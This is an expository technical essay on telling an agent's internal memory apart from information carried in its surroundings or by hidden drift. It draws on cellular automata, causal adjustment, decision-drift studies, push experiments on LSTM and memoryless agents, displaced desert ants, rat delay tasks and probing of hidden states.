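Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared transfer entropy with information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once by the same rule. Under the rule they used, number 54, a cell changes state if at least one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays the same. They measured how much a cell's left-hand neighbour contributes to the cell's next state. The transfer entropy was 0.080 bits given the cell's last 16 states, and 0.193 bits given the right-hand neighbour's state as well, a version they call *complete* transfer entropy. The information flow was 0.523 bits.

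The size of the flow follows from the rule. If the right-hand neighbour is 1, the cell changes state whatever the left-hand neighbour does. If the right-hand neighbour is 0, the left-hand neighbour decides whether the cell changes. The left-hand neighbour therefore has one bit of influence about half the time, which averages to about half a bit.

Transfer entropy is lower because much of the automaton consists of a regular background in which cells repeat a cycle of up to four steps. A cell's own past predicts its next state there almost perfectly, so the neighbour adds almost nothing. Changing the neighbour would still change the cell's next state, so the flow is high. Transfer entropy is high at the *gliders*, patterns that travel across the background, because a cell's own past does little to predict their arrival. The flow is about the same at gliders as in the background because the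 same rule operates in both places.

Lizier and Prokopenko argue that both results are correct but concern different questions. Information flow describes which parts of a system affect which, and transfer entropy describes where new information appears from an observer's point of view. They recommend establishing the causes first and measuring transfer only from those.

Their view holds up, and the background shows why it matters for memory. If a cell's next state depended only on its current one, its cycle could last at most two steps, because it has only two states. To sustain a four-step cycle, the cell has to leave information in its neighbours and get it back later. An observer who sees that the cell's past predicts its future might conclude that the cell stores the whole cycle, but much of that information is stored outside it.

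Both kinds of transfer entropy depend heavily on what the analyst treats as known. With a history of one state instead of 16, the complete version rose to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the flow. This version holds constant only the cell's direct causes, which are its own last state and the other neighbour. Lizier and Prokopenko suggest it as the next best option when nobody can intervene, but it requires knowing the direct causes, which in most studies is what the analyst is trying to find out. Leaving them out can be seriously misleading. The simpler transfer entropy from a cell two places away, which cannot affect the outcome in a single step, was similar to that from the adjacent cell. The complete version, which held the direct causes constant, was correctly zero.

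### When a record contains the interventional answer

Sometimes an analyst can calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. The most common method is Pearl's *back-door adjustment*. To find the effect of X on A, the analyst needs a set of recorded variables U that meets two conditions: X does not influence any of them, and together they block every route between X and A that begins with an arrow into X. Such routes create associations that have nothing to do with the effect of X. The adjustment is

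P(a | do(X = x)) = Σ P(a | x, u) P(u), summed over the values u

In the cue example, F influences both X and the remembering agent's action, and U can be F alone. Take q = 0.016 and ask how likely A = 1 is when the analyst sets X to 1. In the record, P(A = 1 | X = 1) is 0.984. The adjustment gives

P(A = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(A = 1 | X = 1, F = 1) × ½ + P(A = 1 | X = 1, F = 0) × ½ = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

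This answer is correct because setting X has no effect on an agent that ignores it. The same calculation gives 1 for the reading agent. The analyst can then compute the full score of one bit for the remembering agent without intervening on either agent.

Selecting runs has the same effect. If an analyst keeps every run in which X and F disagree and an equal number in which they agree, X gives no information about F in that sample, and the passive estimate is one bit.

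Both methods need *coverage*, meaning that every combination to be compared must occur in the record. If q = 0, X is never 1 when F is 0, so P(A = 1 | X = 1, F = 0) cannot be estimated from the record and could be anything from 0 to 1. The adjusted probability could then be anything from ½ to 1, with the remembering agent at one end and the reading agent at the other. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. Déletang and colleagues produce the missing combination themselves when they push an agent to the opposite wall.

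Lizier and Prokopenko encountered this problem when they checked their measure by treating each cell as if it might depend on two neighbours on either side. Rule 54 never produces some of the combinations that this calculation requires. They could complete the calculation only because they knew the rule.

In a classic example from the philosophy of causation, a short circuit starts a fire if there is flammable material nearby, but other things, such as an overturned oil stove, can start one too. If the record never includes a short circuit near flammable material without another trigger present, transfer entropy cannot reveal that short circuits cause fires.

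An agent that sometimes acts at random will, in principle, eventually do everything, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the agent takes a random action on 5% of steps, chosen from four possible moves, and needs three sideways moves in a row to cross the corridor against its usual policy. The chance that it starts such a crossing at any given step and completes it is (0.05 × ¼)³, or about two in a million.

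Besides coverage, the adjustment requires the analyst to have recorded the common causes of X and A. If one of them is missing, the formula will give the wrong answer even if every combination of the recorded variables occurs.

### A condition that drifts

An unrecorded cause that changes slowly can make an agent seem to remember things when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has an internal bit D that flips with probability 0.01 at each step, regardless of anything the agent sees or does. It goes right when D is 1 and left when D is 0. The previous action reveals the previous value of D, which is nearly always still the current one. If the observations carry no relevant information, the passive estimate is

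I(A; previous action | X) = 1 − H(0.01) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits

where H(0.01) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. This agent has not stored anything it observed. A second agent remembers its last action and repeats it with probability 0.99. If both start with a fair coin flip, they produce every possible sequence of actions with the same probability. An analyst could separate them by forcing one turn to the right. On the next step, the agent that copies itself would go right 99% of the time, and the drifting agent only half the time.

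The example generalises to any agent with a drifting condition. Another agent could have no such condition but remember everything it has observed and done, and pick each action with the probability that this history implies. The two would leave statistically identical records. An analyst can distinguish them from a record only by assuming something about the form of the drift or of the memory.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have met this problem in studies of perceptual decisions. In a typical experiment, an animal or a person judges hundreds of stimuli, for instance whether more clicks came from the left or the right. The choices often depend on earlier trials, and researchers usually interpret this dependence as learning or as a strategy such as "win-stay, lose-switch" (repeating a choice after a reward and changing it after an error).

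Lak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low*, showed by simulation that slow drift can produce the same pattern. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, reproduced the result. Their simulated agent receives a noisy impression of the stimulus s and answers "right" if it exceeds a criterion b:

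P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − b)/β))

where β sets the amount of noise. The criterion takes a small random step on every trial, and previous trials have no influence on it. Even so, the agent seemed to repeat its earlier choices, and did so more after errors than after correct answers. Errors are more common when the criterion has moved a long way from its proper position, and at those times the agent also favours one side most strongly.

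The agent also seemed more influenced by the previous trial if that trial was hard and the agent had answered it correctly. This came from selecting trials by outcome. The agent gets easy trials right wherever its criterion lies, but tends to get hard ones right when the criterion favours the correct side. Looking only at trials that follow a correct answer to a hard one therefore selects for periods when the criterion favoured that answer. If the experimenter chooses every stimulus at random and the analyst keeps all the trials, the previous stimulus cannot predict the criterion's drift.

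Drift makes a choice resemble both the one before it and the one after it, but a trial can only truly influence later choices. Lak and colleagues therefore removed the effect of drift by subtracting each trial's apparent influence on the previous choice from its apparent influence on the next. They argue that drift does not explain the history effects in their data.

The subtraction works in a simulation with drift and no real history effects, but Gupta and Brody found that it fails for most of the strategies they tried. One of their simulated agents repeated choices that had earned a reward, ignored errors, and had no drift. The subtraction made it appear to switch after errors. Because this agent was usually right and repeated its successes, each choice tended to match the one before it, including choices that turned out to be errors. Real memory therefore also creates correlations that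 seem to run backwards in time, and the subtraction treated this one as drift and removed it from a true effect of zero.

They propose fitting a model with both a drifting criterion and an effect of the last choice and its outcome. On simulated data, the model recovered the true strategy from as few as 1,000 trials, as long as the criterion's random steps were smaller than the noise in perception. They also analysed 19 rats, averaging about 50,000 trials each. The subtraction assigned much the same win-stay, lose-switch strategy to every rat, while the fitted model preserved the differences between them. The simulations are better evidence for the model because nobody knows the rats' true strategies.

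Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated groups of 50 agents whose previous response had no effect on the next one. The agents still appeared to repeat their responses, and this apparent tendency grew as the fluctuations in their decision criterion became larger and more persistent. The paper's model pools data across participants and needs only about 500 trials from each. It also estimates the persistence of the fluctuations as a coefficient between 0 (each trial is independent) and 1 (the criterion wanders without returning). Gupta and Brody had fixed this coefficient at 0.9995. In data from 20 people, Vloeberghs and colleagues estimated values between 0.81 and 0.96. When they simulated data with those values, fixing the coefficient at 0.9995 made the recovered criterion less accurate.

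These models succeed because they assume that the criterion drifts in a particular way and that history affects choices only through the last trial. An agent would violate the second assumption if it kept a slowly fading average of its choices over many trials and leaned towards the side it had favoured, and an analyst using these models could then mistake its memory for drift.

### Unrelated trends

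Slow drift can also make an agent's behaviour appear related to events that have no connection with it. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons with drifting activity over 200 trials, along with an independently generated behavioural variable. He then used linear regression to predict the variable from the neurons. The relationship was significant by the standard test in all 1,000 simulations, both when the variable switched between two values in blocks and when it drifted continuously.

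The test counts each trial as independent evidence, but neighbouring trials in a slow trend are nearly identical. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 demonstration in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of the whole experiment. By that standard, an unlimited record of an agent must contain an unlimited number of independent runs. One very long run can replace them only under extra assumptions, such as *stationarity*, meaning that the probabilities do not depend on when the run began.

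Several popular remedies, including cross-validation and removing the trend before the analysis, gave false positive rates of up to 100% in his simulations. The best method applies when the experimenter has generated one of the variables at random. The analyst draws many new sequences by the same random procedure and checks whether the real sequence predicts the other variable better than the new ones do. To test an agent's memory, an analyst could compare the real sequence of cues with newly drawn ones. If the experimenter cannot control either variable, the analyst can pair the behaviour in each session with the neural activity from another session. This requires at least five sessions, and a third factor may still explain the result. For example, the recordings and the performance may both deteriorate over time.

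Of the methods he compared, only the one with a randomly generated variable can show a causal relationship. In the cue example, that variable is the coin flip at the start. Since chance alone determines F, any association between F and the action means that F influences the action. When q = 0, the record therefore shows that the past influences the action, but not whether that influence passes through the agent's memory or through X.

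### Past actions in place of past circumstances

The persistent cause can also lie outside the agent. Suppose a driver reacts only to a traffic light, braking at red and driving at green. The light changes on one step in a hundred, and the log doesn't include it. The driver's last action is then the best available clue to the light's colour, and so to the next action. By the same calculation as for the drifting agent, the passive estimate is again 0.92 bits, even though this driver has no memory.

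Imitation learning trains a network to predict an expert's actions from logs like this one. Here the network would learn to repeat its previous action with probability 0.99. Its predictions on the log would be right 99% of the time, but on the road it would stop and start regardless of the light. If it always took the most likely action, it would never move again after braking once. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. It can arise even when the training images show the light, because repeating the last action is easy to learn and fails only on the rare steps when the light changes.

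The driver uses no memory, while the network relies on memory alone. Logs that omit the light still give the same estimate of memory use for both, as long as the network picks actions with the probabilities it has learned. Making each of them brake for one step while the light is green would reveal the difference, because the driver would set off again and the network would usually go on braking.

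Recording the light would correct the estimate for the driver, because the current observation would then account for every action. An analyst who finds that actions depend on history should therefore check what the agent could see that is missing from the log.

### Whether a drifting condition is memory

If memory means an influence of the agent's own past, a condition that drifts over time counts as memory only if the agent's observations or actions can change it. A robot whose steering pulls to one side as the room warms up isn't showing memory, because nothing it observes or does changes the temperature. But if a robot slows down when its battery is low, and driving drains the battery, its speed depends on how far it has travelled. The battery's charge is a crude, unintended memory of the robot's past actions.

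Gupta and Brody mention attention, arousal and motivation as possible sources of drift. These often depend only partly on the task. An animal's motivation to earn water may fluctuate for unrelated reasons, but it will also fall once the animal has drunk enough. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to vary what happened earlier, for example by giving extra water at random times, and see whether later choices change.

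The conclusion is different for memory capacity, because an imitation of the agent with the drifting bit D would need two memory states to remember whether it last went left or right, and the real agent also carries a two-valued variable from step to step. If the cause of the drift lies inside the agent and the log includes everything else that affects it, the passive estimate is still a valid lower bound on the number of internal conditions that persist over time, but it does not bound the number of observations the agent can store.

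Which verdict matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone building a simulation of the agent has to include the drift to get realistic behaviour. The drift is irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether the agent could carry information from one room to another, since nothing the agent sees can alter it.

### Bounds on behaviour in new circumstances

A record that cannot give the interventional answer may still narrow it to a range, as it did when q = 0 and the adjusted probability had to lie between ½ and 1. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive such limits for an agent that is competent at its task. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model, with utility between 0 and 1. The model must correctly predict the effects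 of every decision in the original environment, but it may be wrong about how they come about.

An observer knows how often each outcome follows each decision. The environment then changes, so that a variable Z always takes the value z, and the agent knows about the change. The observer wants to rule out some decision d*. If the agent has no further information about the case in front of it, the condition in their main theorem reduces to the existence of another decision d with

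P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) × E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d(z) is the probability of z after decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility when z occurs after that decision. The left side is the lowest utility d could have in the new environment, assuming it fails completely whenever Z would normally have taken another value. The right side is the highest utility d* could have, assuming it succeeds in all such cases. The observer can exclude d* only if its highest possible utility is below the lowest possible utility of some d. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so if no decision d satisfies the condition, some causal model that fits the record perfectly would lead the agent to choose d*.

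Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. An unrecorded trait of the patient affects both blood pressure and recovery. A second drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at a level that 40% of patients have naturally. In the record, treatment 1 succeeds in all patients with that level, and treatment 0 in half of them. For the other 60%, the record does not show how well either treatment works at the new level. Treatment 1 might therefore succeed in 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot exclude either choice. Two models consistent with the record illustrate this: one gives success rates of 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, and the other gives 40% and 80%.

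The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose z is equally likely after both decisions. Even if d has always succeeded and d* has always failed, z must occur more than half the time. If their average utilities are 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, z must occur in more than 62.5% of cases. Watching the agent in several environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables tightens the limits. If the observer knows only that something about Z will change, but not how, they cannot rule out any decision, however large the record.

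Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. In the medical example, treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could be as low as −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as −0.8. The observer could predict the agent's choice only if one of these minimums were above zero. If the agent's model can differ slightly from the record (a total variation distance of 0.1), the minimums fall to −0.55 and −0.88.

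These results concern an agent that knows about the change and chooses again in response. In most tests of memory, the agent follows a fixed policy and doesn't know that anyone has interfered. The analyst then doesn't need assumptions about utility, but can't infer from the agent's competence how it will respond to a combination of cue and observation that it has never encountered.

A more complete record would not necessarily help either. In the medical example, the hidden trait has five possible values and completely determines blood pressure. Even if the analyst recorded the trait and tried to apply the back-door adjustment, the record would contain no cases of the relevant blood pressure among patients with three of the five values, because they never have it naturally. Someone would have to give those patients the second drug to find out how the treatments work for them.

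## Testing memory by changing the agent's surroundings

When a record never contains the combination of cue and position that would distinguish two agents, an analyst can create it. At the end of their passive study, Dann and colleagues ask whether manipulating an agent's observations and rewards would improve the memory estimate, and propose that finding the situations that demand the most memory could itself be a reinforcement-learning task. These tests change only the agent's surroundings, so they work on an animal or on a program whose code the analyst can't see.

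### The procedure

An *external carrier* is anything in the surroundings that could hold information about a cue until the agent acts on it. The test has four steps.

1. List the possible carriers. The agent's position is one. Others are the direction it faces, marks it has left, objects it has moved, and other agents that have reacted to it.
2. Let the agent observe the cue and then act freely for long enough that a carrier could have picked up the information.
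3. Set one carrier to a value chosen at random, regardless of the cue, and leave everything else alone.
4. Let the agent finish, and compare the outcomes.

In the maze with the wide corridor, F is the floor at the start, P the agent's position midway and T the turn. The analyst takes the runs in which the agent was put at the right wall, and compares those that began on grass with those that began on sand:

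P(T = l | do(P = r), F = g) against P(T = l | do(P = r), F = s)

If the agent turns differently after different cues when placed at the same wall, the cue affected the turn through something other than position. The analyst can also hold the cue fixed and compare turns at the two walls, which shows whether position affects the turn. An agent that sometimes relies on its memory and sometimes on the wall would show both effects.

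Because the destination must not depend on the cue, about half of the pushes will leave the agent on the side it had already chosen. These runs are useful because they show how being moved affects the agent even when it stays on the same side.

The conclusion depends on how complete the list of carriers is. In a simulation, the analyst can compare the entire state of the world after each cue and find every difference. Déletang and colleagues use a simulator that can also rewind and branch a run, so an analyst can replay it with and without a push while keeping all chance events the same. In a real room, a successful test shows only that the information was not held entirely in the carriers the experimenter changed.

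### The floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues tried the test on two agents whose design they knew. Both had learned to find the reward in the wide-corridor maze by going left after grass and right after sand. One agent has a layer of LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network). The other is a convolutional network that processes the current view and can't store anything between steps.

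The researchers suspected that an agent might use the nearest wall as a reminder of the cue. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, they let the agent take three steps and then pushed it to the opposite wall. They used 1,000 simulated runs for each case and estimated these probabilities:

| Event | Starting floor | LSTM agent | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the correct end, no push | Grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
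| Reaches the correct end, no push | Sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Is on the matching side midway, no push | Grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Is on the matching side midway, no push | Sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Reaches the correct end after a push to the opposite wall | Grass | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Reaches the correct end after a push to the opposite wall | Sand | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Without a push, both agents chose correctly in at least 97.7% of runs. The push did not change the LSTM agent's results, but it sent the memoryless agent to the wrong end nearly every time.

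The value 0.996 appears so often because the researchers estimated probabilities from a flat prior, which treats every possible probability as equally likely before any data are collected. With this prior, k successes in n runs give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which can never reach 0 or 1. For 250 runs, the highest possible estimate is 251/252 = 0.996 and the lowest is 1/252 = 0.004. For 1,000 runs, the highest would be 0.999, so each combination of cue and push probably had about 250 runs. The LSTM agent may therefore have succeeded in every pushed run, and the memoryless agent may have failed in every pushed run that began on sand.

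Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals and acknowledge this gap. If the LSTM agent did succeed in all 250 runs, its true failure rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The difference between the two agents is far too large to be due to chance.

In the table, the agent without memory ended up on the left in 10.7% of runs when the researchers pushed it to the right wall after grass, but in at most about 2% of runs after sand, when it normally walks along the right side. Without memory, it should behave the same way at the right wall however it got there, so the push must have put it somewhere slightly different from where it stands after sand. The variable P records only which half of the corridor the agent is in, and two tiles in the same half can give different views.

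An analyst who didn't know the agent's design might have mistaken this difference for weak memory. The researchers pushed agents only to the opposite wall, so an agent pushed to the right in a grass run was compared with an unpushed agent in a sand run. Pushing the agent to the same tile in some sand runs would have removed the problem.

### The passive measure on the same two agents

Déletang and colleagues did not apply a passive measure to these agents, but their figures show roughly what it would give. If an agent's current view reveals which side of the corridor it is on, the cue can't add more information about its next action than the uncertainty about the cue that remains:

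I(A; F | X) ≤ H(F | P)

From the published probabilities, this limit is about 0.08 bits for the LSTM agent and about 0.09 bits for the memoryless agent. The true value for the memoryless agent is exactly zero, because only the current view affects its actions. This is the earlier example of a cue and its trace with q close to zero.

The calculation covers only information about the cue. The LSTM agent's actions might also depend on other parts of its past, such as its last move, and a full passive estimate would include that dependence. But an analyst looking for memory of the starting floor would find almost none in either agent.

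With randomised positions, the same calculation gives about 0.96 bits for the LSTM agent. The flat prior could account for all of the missing 0.04 bits. For the memoryless agent, the calculation gives between 0.01 and 0.02 bits, which is due to the mismatched tiles rather than memory.

The passive estimate of history dependence therefore misses the LSTM agent's memory, but it doesn't attribute memory to the memoryless agent. Déletang and colleagues warn about a different mistake, which is to conclude that an agent has internal memory because it succeeds at a task that requires remembering a cue. That inference also relies on passive observation, and it is correct for the LSTM agent but wrong for the memoryless one.

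The LSTM agent walks along the wall even though it doesn't need to. Déletang and colleagues point out that both agents take the most direct path. Once the cue has determined that an agent will turn left, the agent loses nothing by moving left early, so its position matches the cue as a by-product. The same will happen in any task that lets an agent start towards its goal before the moment of choice.

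A long enough record would still reveal the LSTM agent's memory. After grass, the agent was on the left midway with probability 0.984 but finished on the left with probability 0.996. So in at least 1.2% of grass runs, it strayed to the right and came back without being pushed. A record of 100,000 runs would contain about 600 such cases. They would be evidence of memory if the agent also passed through the same tiles after sand and went on to the right. An analyst would have to look for them in the corridor, because by the time the agent reaches the junction, it may be back on the left, where its view will again match its turn.

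### What a failed push leaves open

Déletang and colleagues write that if a pushed agent continues on its new course, the analyst can conclude that it is off-loading memory onto its environment. That was true of their memoryless agent, which had nowhere else to store information, but the conclusion doesn't follow for an agent of unknown design.

The agent might remember the cue but be unable to use it from an unfamiliar position. A push creates a combination that the agent rarely meets by itself, such as a memory of grass and a view of the right wall. The LSTM agent handled this combination, perhaps because it had wandered widely early in training, when its actions were mostly random. An agent trained to imitate an expert who always walks along the matching wall would lack this experience, so it might store the cue perfectly and still not have learned what to do on the wrong side.

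The push might also erase the memory. A recurrent network updates its hidden state with every observation. During training, the right wall almost always appeared with sand, so a network could learn to treat the wall as evidence about the cue. Such an agent would remember grass until the push and then replace that memory. It would fail the test in the same way as an agent that never stored anything.

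An analyst can separate these possibilities by varying how far they push the agent. In the middle of the corridor, the agent sees neither wall, so it has no external reminder, correct or false. If it still reaches the correct end from there, it has kept the cue in memory. The analyst can also push the agent one tile at a time instead of across the whole corridor, to see whether performance falls gradually with distance or only when the opposite wall comes into view.

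It also helps to compare outcomes after the two cues instead of counting correct turns. Suppose an agent placed at the right wall goes left in half the runs that began on grass and in 2% of those that began on sand. It fails half the time after grass, but the cue still affects its turn, and must do so through something other than the agent's position. If the outcomes don't differ between cues, the remaining option is to examine or change the agent's hidden state directly.

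### Displaced desert ants

Biologists have used displacement for decades to study how animals find their way home. Unlike Simon's hypothetical ant, which only reacts to the ground in front of it, real desert ants navigate partly by *path integration*, continually updating a record of their direction and distance from the start of a journey. This record gives them a *home vector* that points back to the nest. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* get their direction from skylight, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and their distance from visual flow and counting strides.

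*Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden, 2026) reports an experiment in Tunisia that put ants with different histories in the same place. The nest of *Cataglyphis fortis* gives off a plume of carbon dioxide, which returning ants follow to the entrance. The researchers trained ants to visit a feeder 12 m from the nest, caught them there, and released them in a separate area. Some ants ran 2 m of the way "home" before the researchers caught them again, so they had 10 m of home vector left. Others ran the full 12 m and had none left. The researchers then released each ant half a metre downwind of its own nest.

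Over 90% of the ants with 10 m of their vector left ignored the plume and walked away from their nest in a fairly straight line. Of the ants with no vector left, 97% followed the plume into the nest. Both groups faced the same nest, so their current surroundings can't explain the difference. The ants also couldn't have stored the information in their position, because the researchers had carried them there, so they must have brought it with them.

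But an ant that has run further is also more tired and has spent longer in the heat, so memory may not be what changes its behaviour. The main control used ants that had run their whole vector and then searched for the nest until they were 10 m from where the search began. These ants should again have a 10 m vector, this time pointing to the centre of their search, yet 70% of them followed the plume. To find out whether time or heat had changed their behaviour, the researchers kept other ants, with 10 m of their original vector left, in a sunny arena for 10, 60 or 120 minutes before releasing them by the nest. Between 76% and 80% of these ants still ignored the plume, which was not significantly different from the proportion among ants that had not waited. Twelve ants died during the 60-minute wait and fourteen during the 120-minute wait, so the result describes only the survivors.

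The waiting times also show that the vector lasts for at least two hours, since nothing in the arena could have indicated how far an ant still had to go.

The searching ants show that a test can fail to detect a stored quantity. Because a searching ant's widening loops stay centred on one spot, researchers infer that it keeps a vector. Anyone who tested only for plume following would have concluded that most of these ants had no vector. Spehr and colleagues cannot tell whether an ant keeps two vectors or one that it uses differently when searching.

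An agent moved to unfamiliar ground may also show only part of what it remembers. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* reports that 14 ants moved from a feeder to a new area set off in the direction that would have led from the feeder to the nest. They ran only about 40 cm, roughly a third of the distance to the nest, before turning to search. Ants with no vector left showed no preferred direction. The direction of the run is good evidence of memory, but its length would be a poor estimate of the distance the ants had stored.

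*Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* compares ants that knew the route between feeder and nest with ants new to it. On unfamiliar ground, the experienced ants ran off less of their home vector. They may have had an equally good record of the distance but relied on it less without the familiar scenery. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which path integration and the surrounding scene indicated different ways home, and the ants took a direction in between. A push test can also have an intermediate outcome, which scoring each run as a success or failure would hide.

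### Rats that wait by the lever

Laboratory tests of short-term memory have a version of the wall problem. In a common design, a rat presses one of two levers, waits through a delay, and then must choose either the same lever or the other one, depending on the task. A rat that knows the answer before the delay begins can wait next to the correct lever. *Trial-unique, delayed nonmatching-to-location (TUNL)* describes this as a long-standing criticism of such tests.

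Rats do seem to behave like this. *The BACHD Rat Model of Huntington Disease Shows Signs of Fronto-Striatal Dysfunction* tracked rats' movements during the delay. When rats had to choose the lever they had not just pressed, they tended to shift their bodies towards the lever they later chose. On the longest delays, correct choices were associated with favouring the correct side for the whole delay. But a rat that remembered the answer might also drift towards the lever while it waited, just as the LSTM agent walks along the wall, so these observations can't show whether the rat's posture stores the answer or only reflects a memory of it.

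A rat's posture is external memory if the agent is only the rat's brain. If the agent is the whole rat, posture is internal memory, but not the kind that most of these experiments are meant to measure.

Most researchers try to prevent the strategy rather than test for it. In *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors*, rats have to keep poking their noses into a food trough during the delay, which makes it harder to wait in front of a lever. A memory test for dogs, *Cognitive Assessment for Neuropsychological Impairments in Dogs (CANID)*, interrupts the delay with a treat on the ground, so the dog has to lower its head and stop staring at the hiding place. TUNL uses many locations on a touchscreen, and the rat can't tell during the delay which one will be correct.

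*Ablating Adult Neurogenesis in the Rat Has No Effect on Spatial Processing* describes an experiment that controlled for a different carrier, scent and other marks inside the maze. Rats collected food from three of six baited arms, spent 1, 20 or 60 minutes in a cage, and then had to find the remaining three. During the wait, the experimenters turned the maze by 60 degrees and cleaned it with alcohol, so a rat could no longer rely on such marks to avoid the arms it had already visited.

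Preventing a strategy shows whether an agent can succeed without it, but not whether the agent normally uses it. A rat that succeeds while poking the trough can remember the answer without standing by the lever, but it might still rely on its position whenever it can. To find out what it normally does, an experimenter would have to randomise the carrier, in this case the rat's position, by letting the rat settle by a lever, moving it to a randomly chosen side, and seeing whether its choice changes.

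Blocking one way of carrying information across the delay doesn't rule out the others. In the TUNL study, rats were filmed under conditions meant to encourage behavioural strategies for bridging the delay, and 18 behaviours were identified that might have helped. Only two were associated with a significant benefit, and about one would be expected to appear beneficial by chance in 18 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. At the same six-second delay, rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, performed no better than chance. This suggests that whatever the other rats were doing depended on the hippocampus, although the damage could also have disrupted a useful posture.

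### Visible paths and smaller agents

An intervention shows whether a trained agent relies on a particular carrier of information. Martin and colleagues study how much smaller an agent can be when its surroundings supply some of the information it needs. They prove that if a history contains an artifact (an observation that guarantees an earlier one), at least one observation can be removed from the history without losing information about the next observation.

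Let H be the history and H′ the same history without the observation that the artifact guarantees. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′) + I(next observation; removed observation | H′)

The last term is zero because the artifact is still in H′ and determines the removed observation. A passive estimate misses the LSTM agent's memory for the same reason. In that case, the view of the wall is the artifact and the cue is the redundant observation.

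The proof requires the artifact to determine both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. A reader who finds a folded corner can infer that she once saw the page unfolded, but unless she can also infer when, no particular entry in her history becomes redundant. The theorem also concerns the number of observations needed to predict what comes next in the environment, not the number of memory states a policy needs.

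For their experiments, Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Every cell has its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The simplest agents score each action by a weighted sum of the pixels they see, with between 16 and 576 weights per action. Some learned in a grid with the shortest path to the goal drawn on it and others in a grid without a path. The researchers repeated each condition 30 times. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the total reward counts successful trips:

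| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Landmarks | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

Agents that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action earned more than three times as much reward as agents with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action, and that the agents had moved part of their memory into the environment.

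This is a broader use of "memory" than the one in the push tests. The weights store what an agent has learned over its whole training, which Martin and colleagues call procedural memory, but not what happened earlier in the current run. These agents choose each action from the current observation alone, so once learning stops, their policies don't depend on history and need only one memory state, with or without a path. The number of weights also determines how much an agent can see. An agent with 16 weights sees a patch of four by four pixels, a quarter of the cell it occupies, while one with 576 sees nine whole cells. A visible path may therefore compensate for a small field of view as much as for a small memory.

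The landmarks are fixed shapes, such as circles and triangles, that don't record where the agent has been. Yet agents with 256 weights on a grid with landmarks did significantly better than agents with 400 weights on an empty grid, which meets the paper's criterion for external memory. This also raises doubt about the criterion, which seems to detect anything that makes places easier to tell apart.

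The experimenters also drew the shortest path. The agent makes its own marks only in the last column, where a trail appears behind it and slowly fades. The evidence there is much weaker. Agents with 256 weights and a trail did significantly better than agents with 400 weights and no path, but the 400-weight agents had also done worse than the 256-weight agents with no path. The difference between 256-weight agents with a trail and those with no path is only about 1.4 standard errors.

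To test how a trained agent uses its trail, the experimenters could replace the trail partway through a run with one from a different run. The new trail might work nearly as well if the agent only uses it to tell cells apart, but it should mislead the agent if the agent uses it as a record of where it has been.

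## Testing memory by changing the agent's internal state

A failed push doesn't show whether the agent never stored the cue, couldn't use it, or lost it when it saw the opposite wall. An analyst who can read and change the agent's internal variables can tell these cases apart. With a program, the analyst saves the hidden state at each step and resumes a run with a different state. In animals, researchers record from neurons and silence them.

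### Reading the hidden state

A *probe* is a small model, usually a linear classifier, that an analyst trains to recover some fact from an agent's internal variables. To look for memory of the starting floor, the analyst saves the hidden state midway along the corridor in many runs and labels each state by its starting floor, "grass" or "sand". The probe learns a weight for each number in the hidden state and classifies the state as "grass" if the weighted sum is above a threshold. The analyst then measures the probe's accuracy on runs not used for training.

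*ALER* (2026) reports probing an agent in a T-shaped maze where extra rules change what the cue requires. In the variant with three such rules, a probe recovered the initial cue from the hidden state with 0.98 accuracy. The cue could also be read from the part of the network that writes to memory, in both failed and successful episodes, so holding the cue was evidently not enough for the agent to turn correctly.

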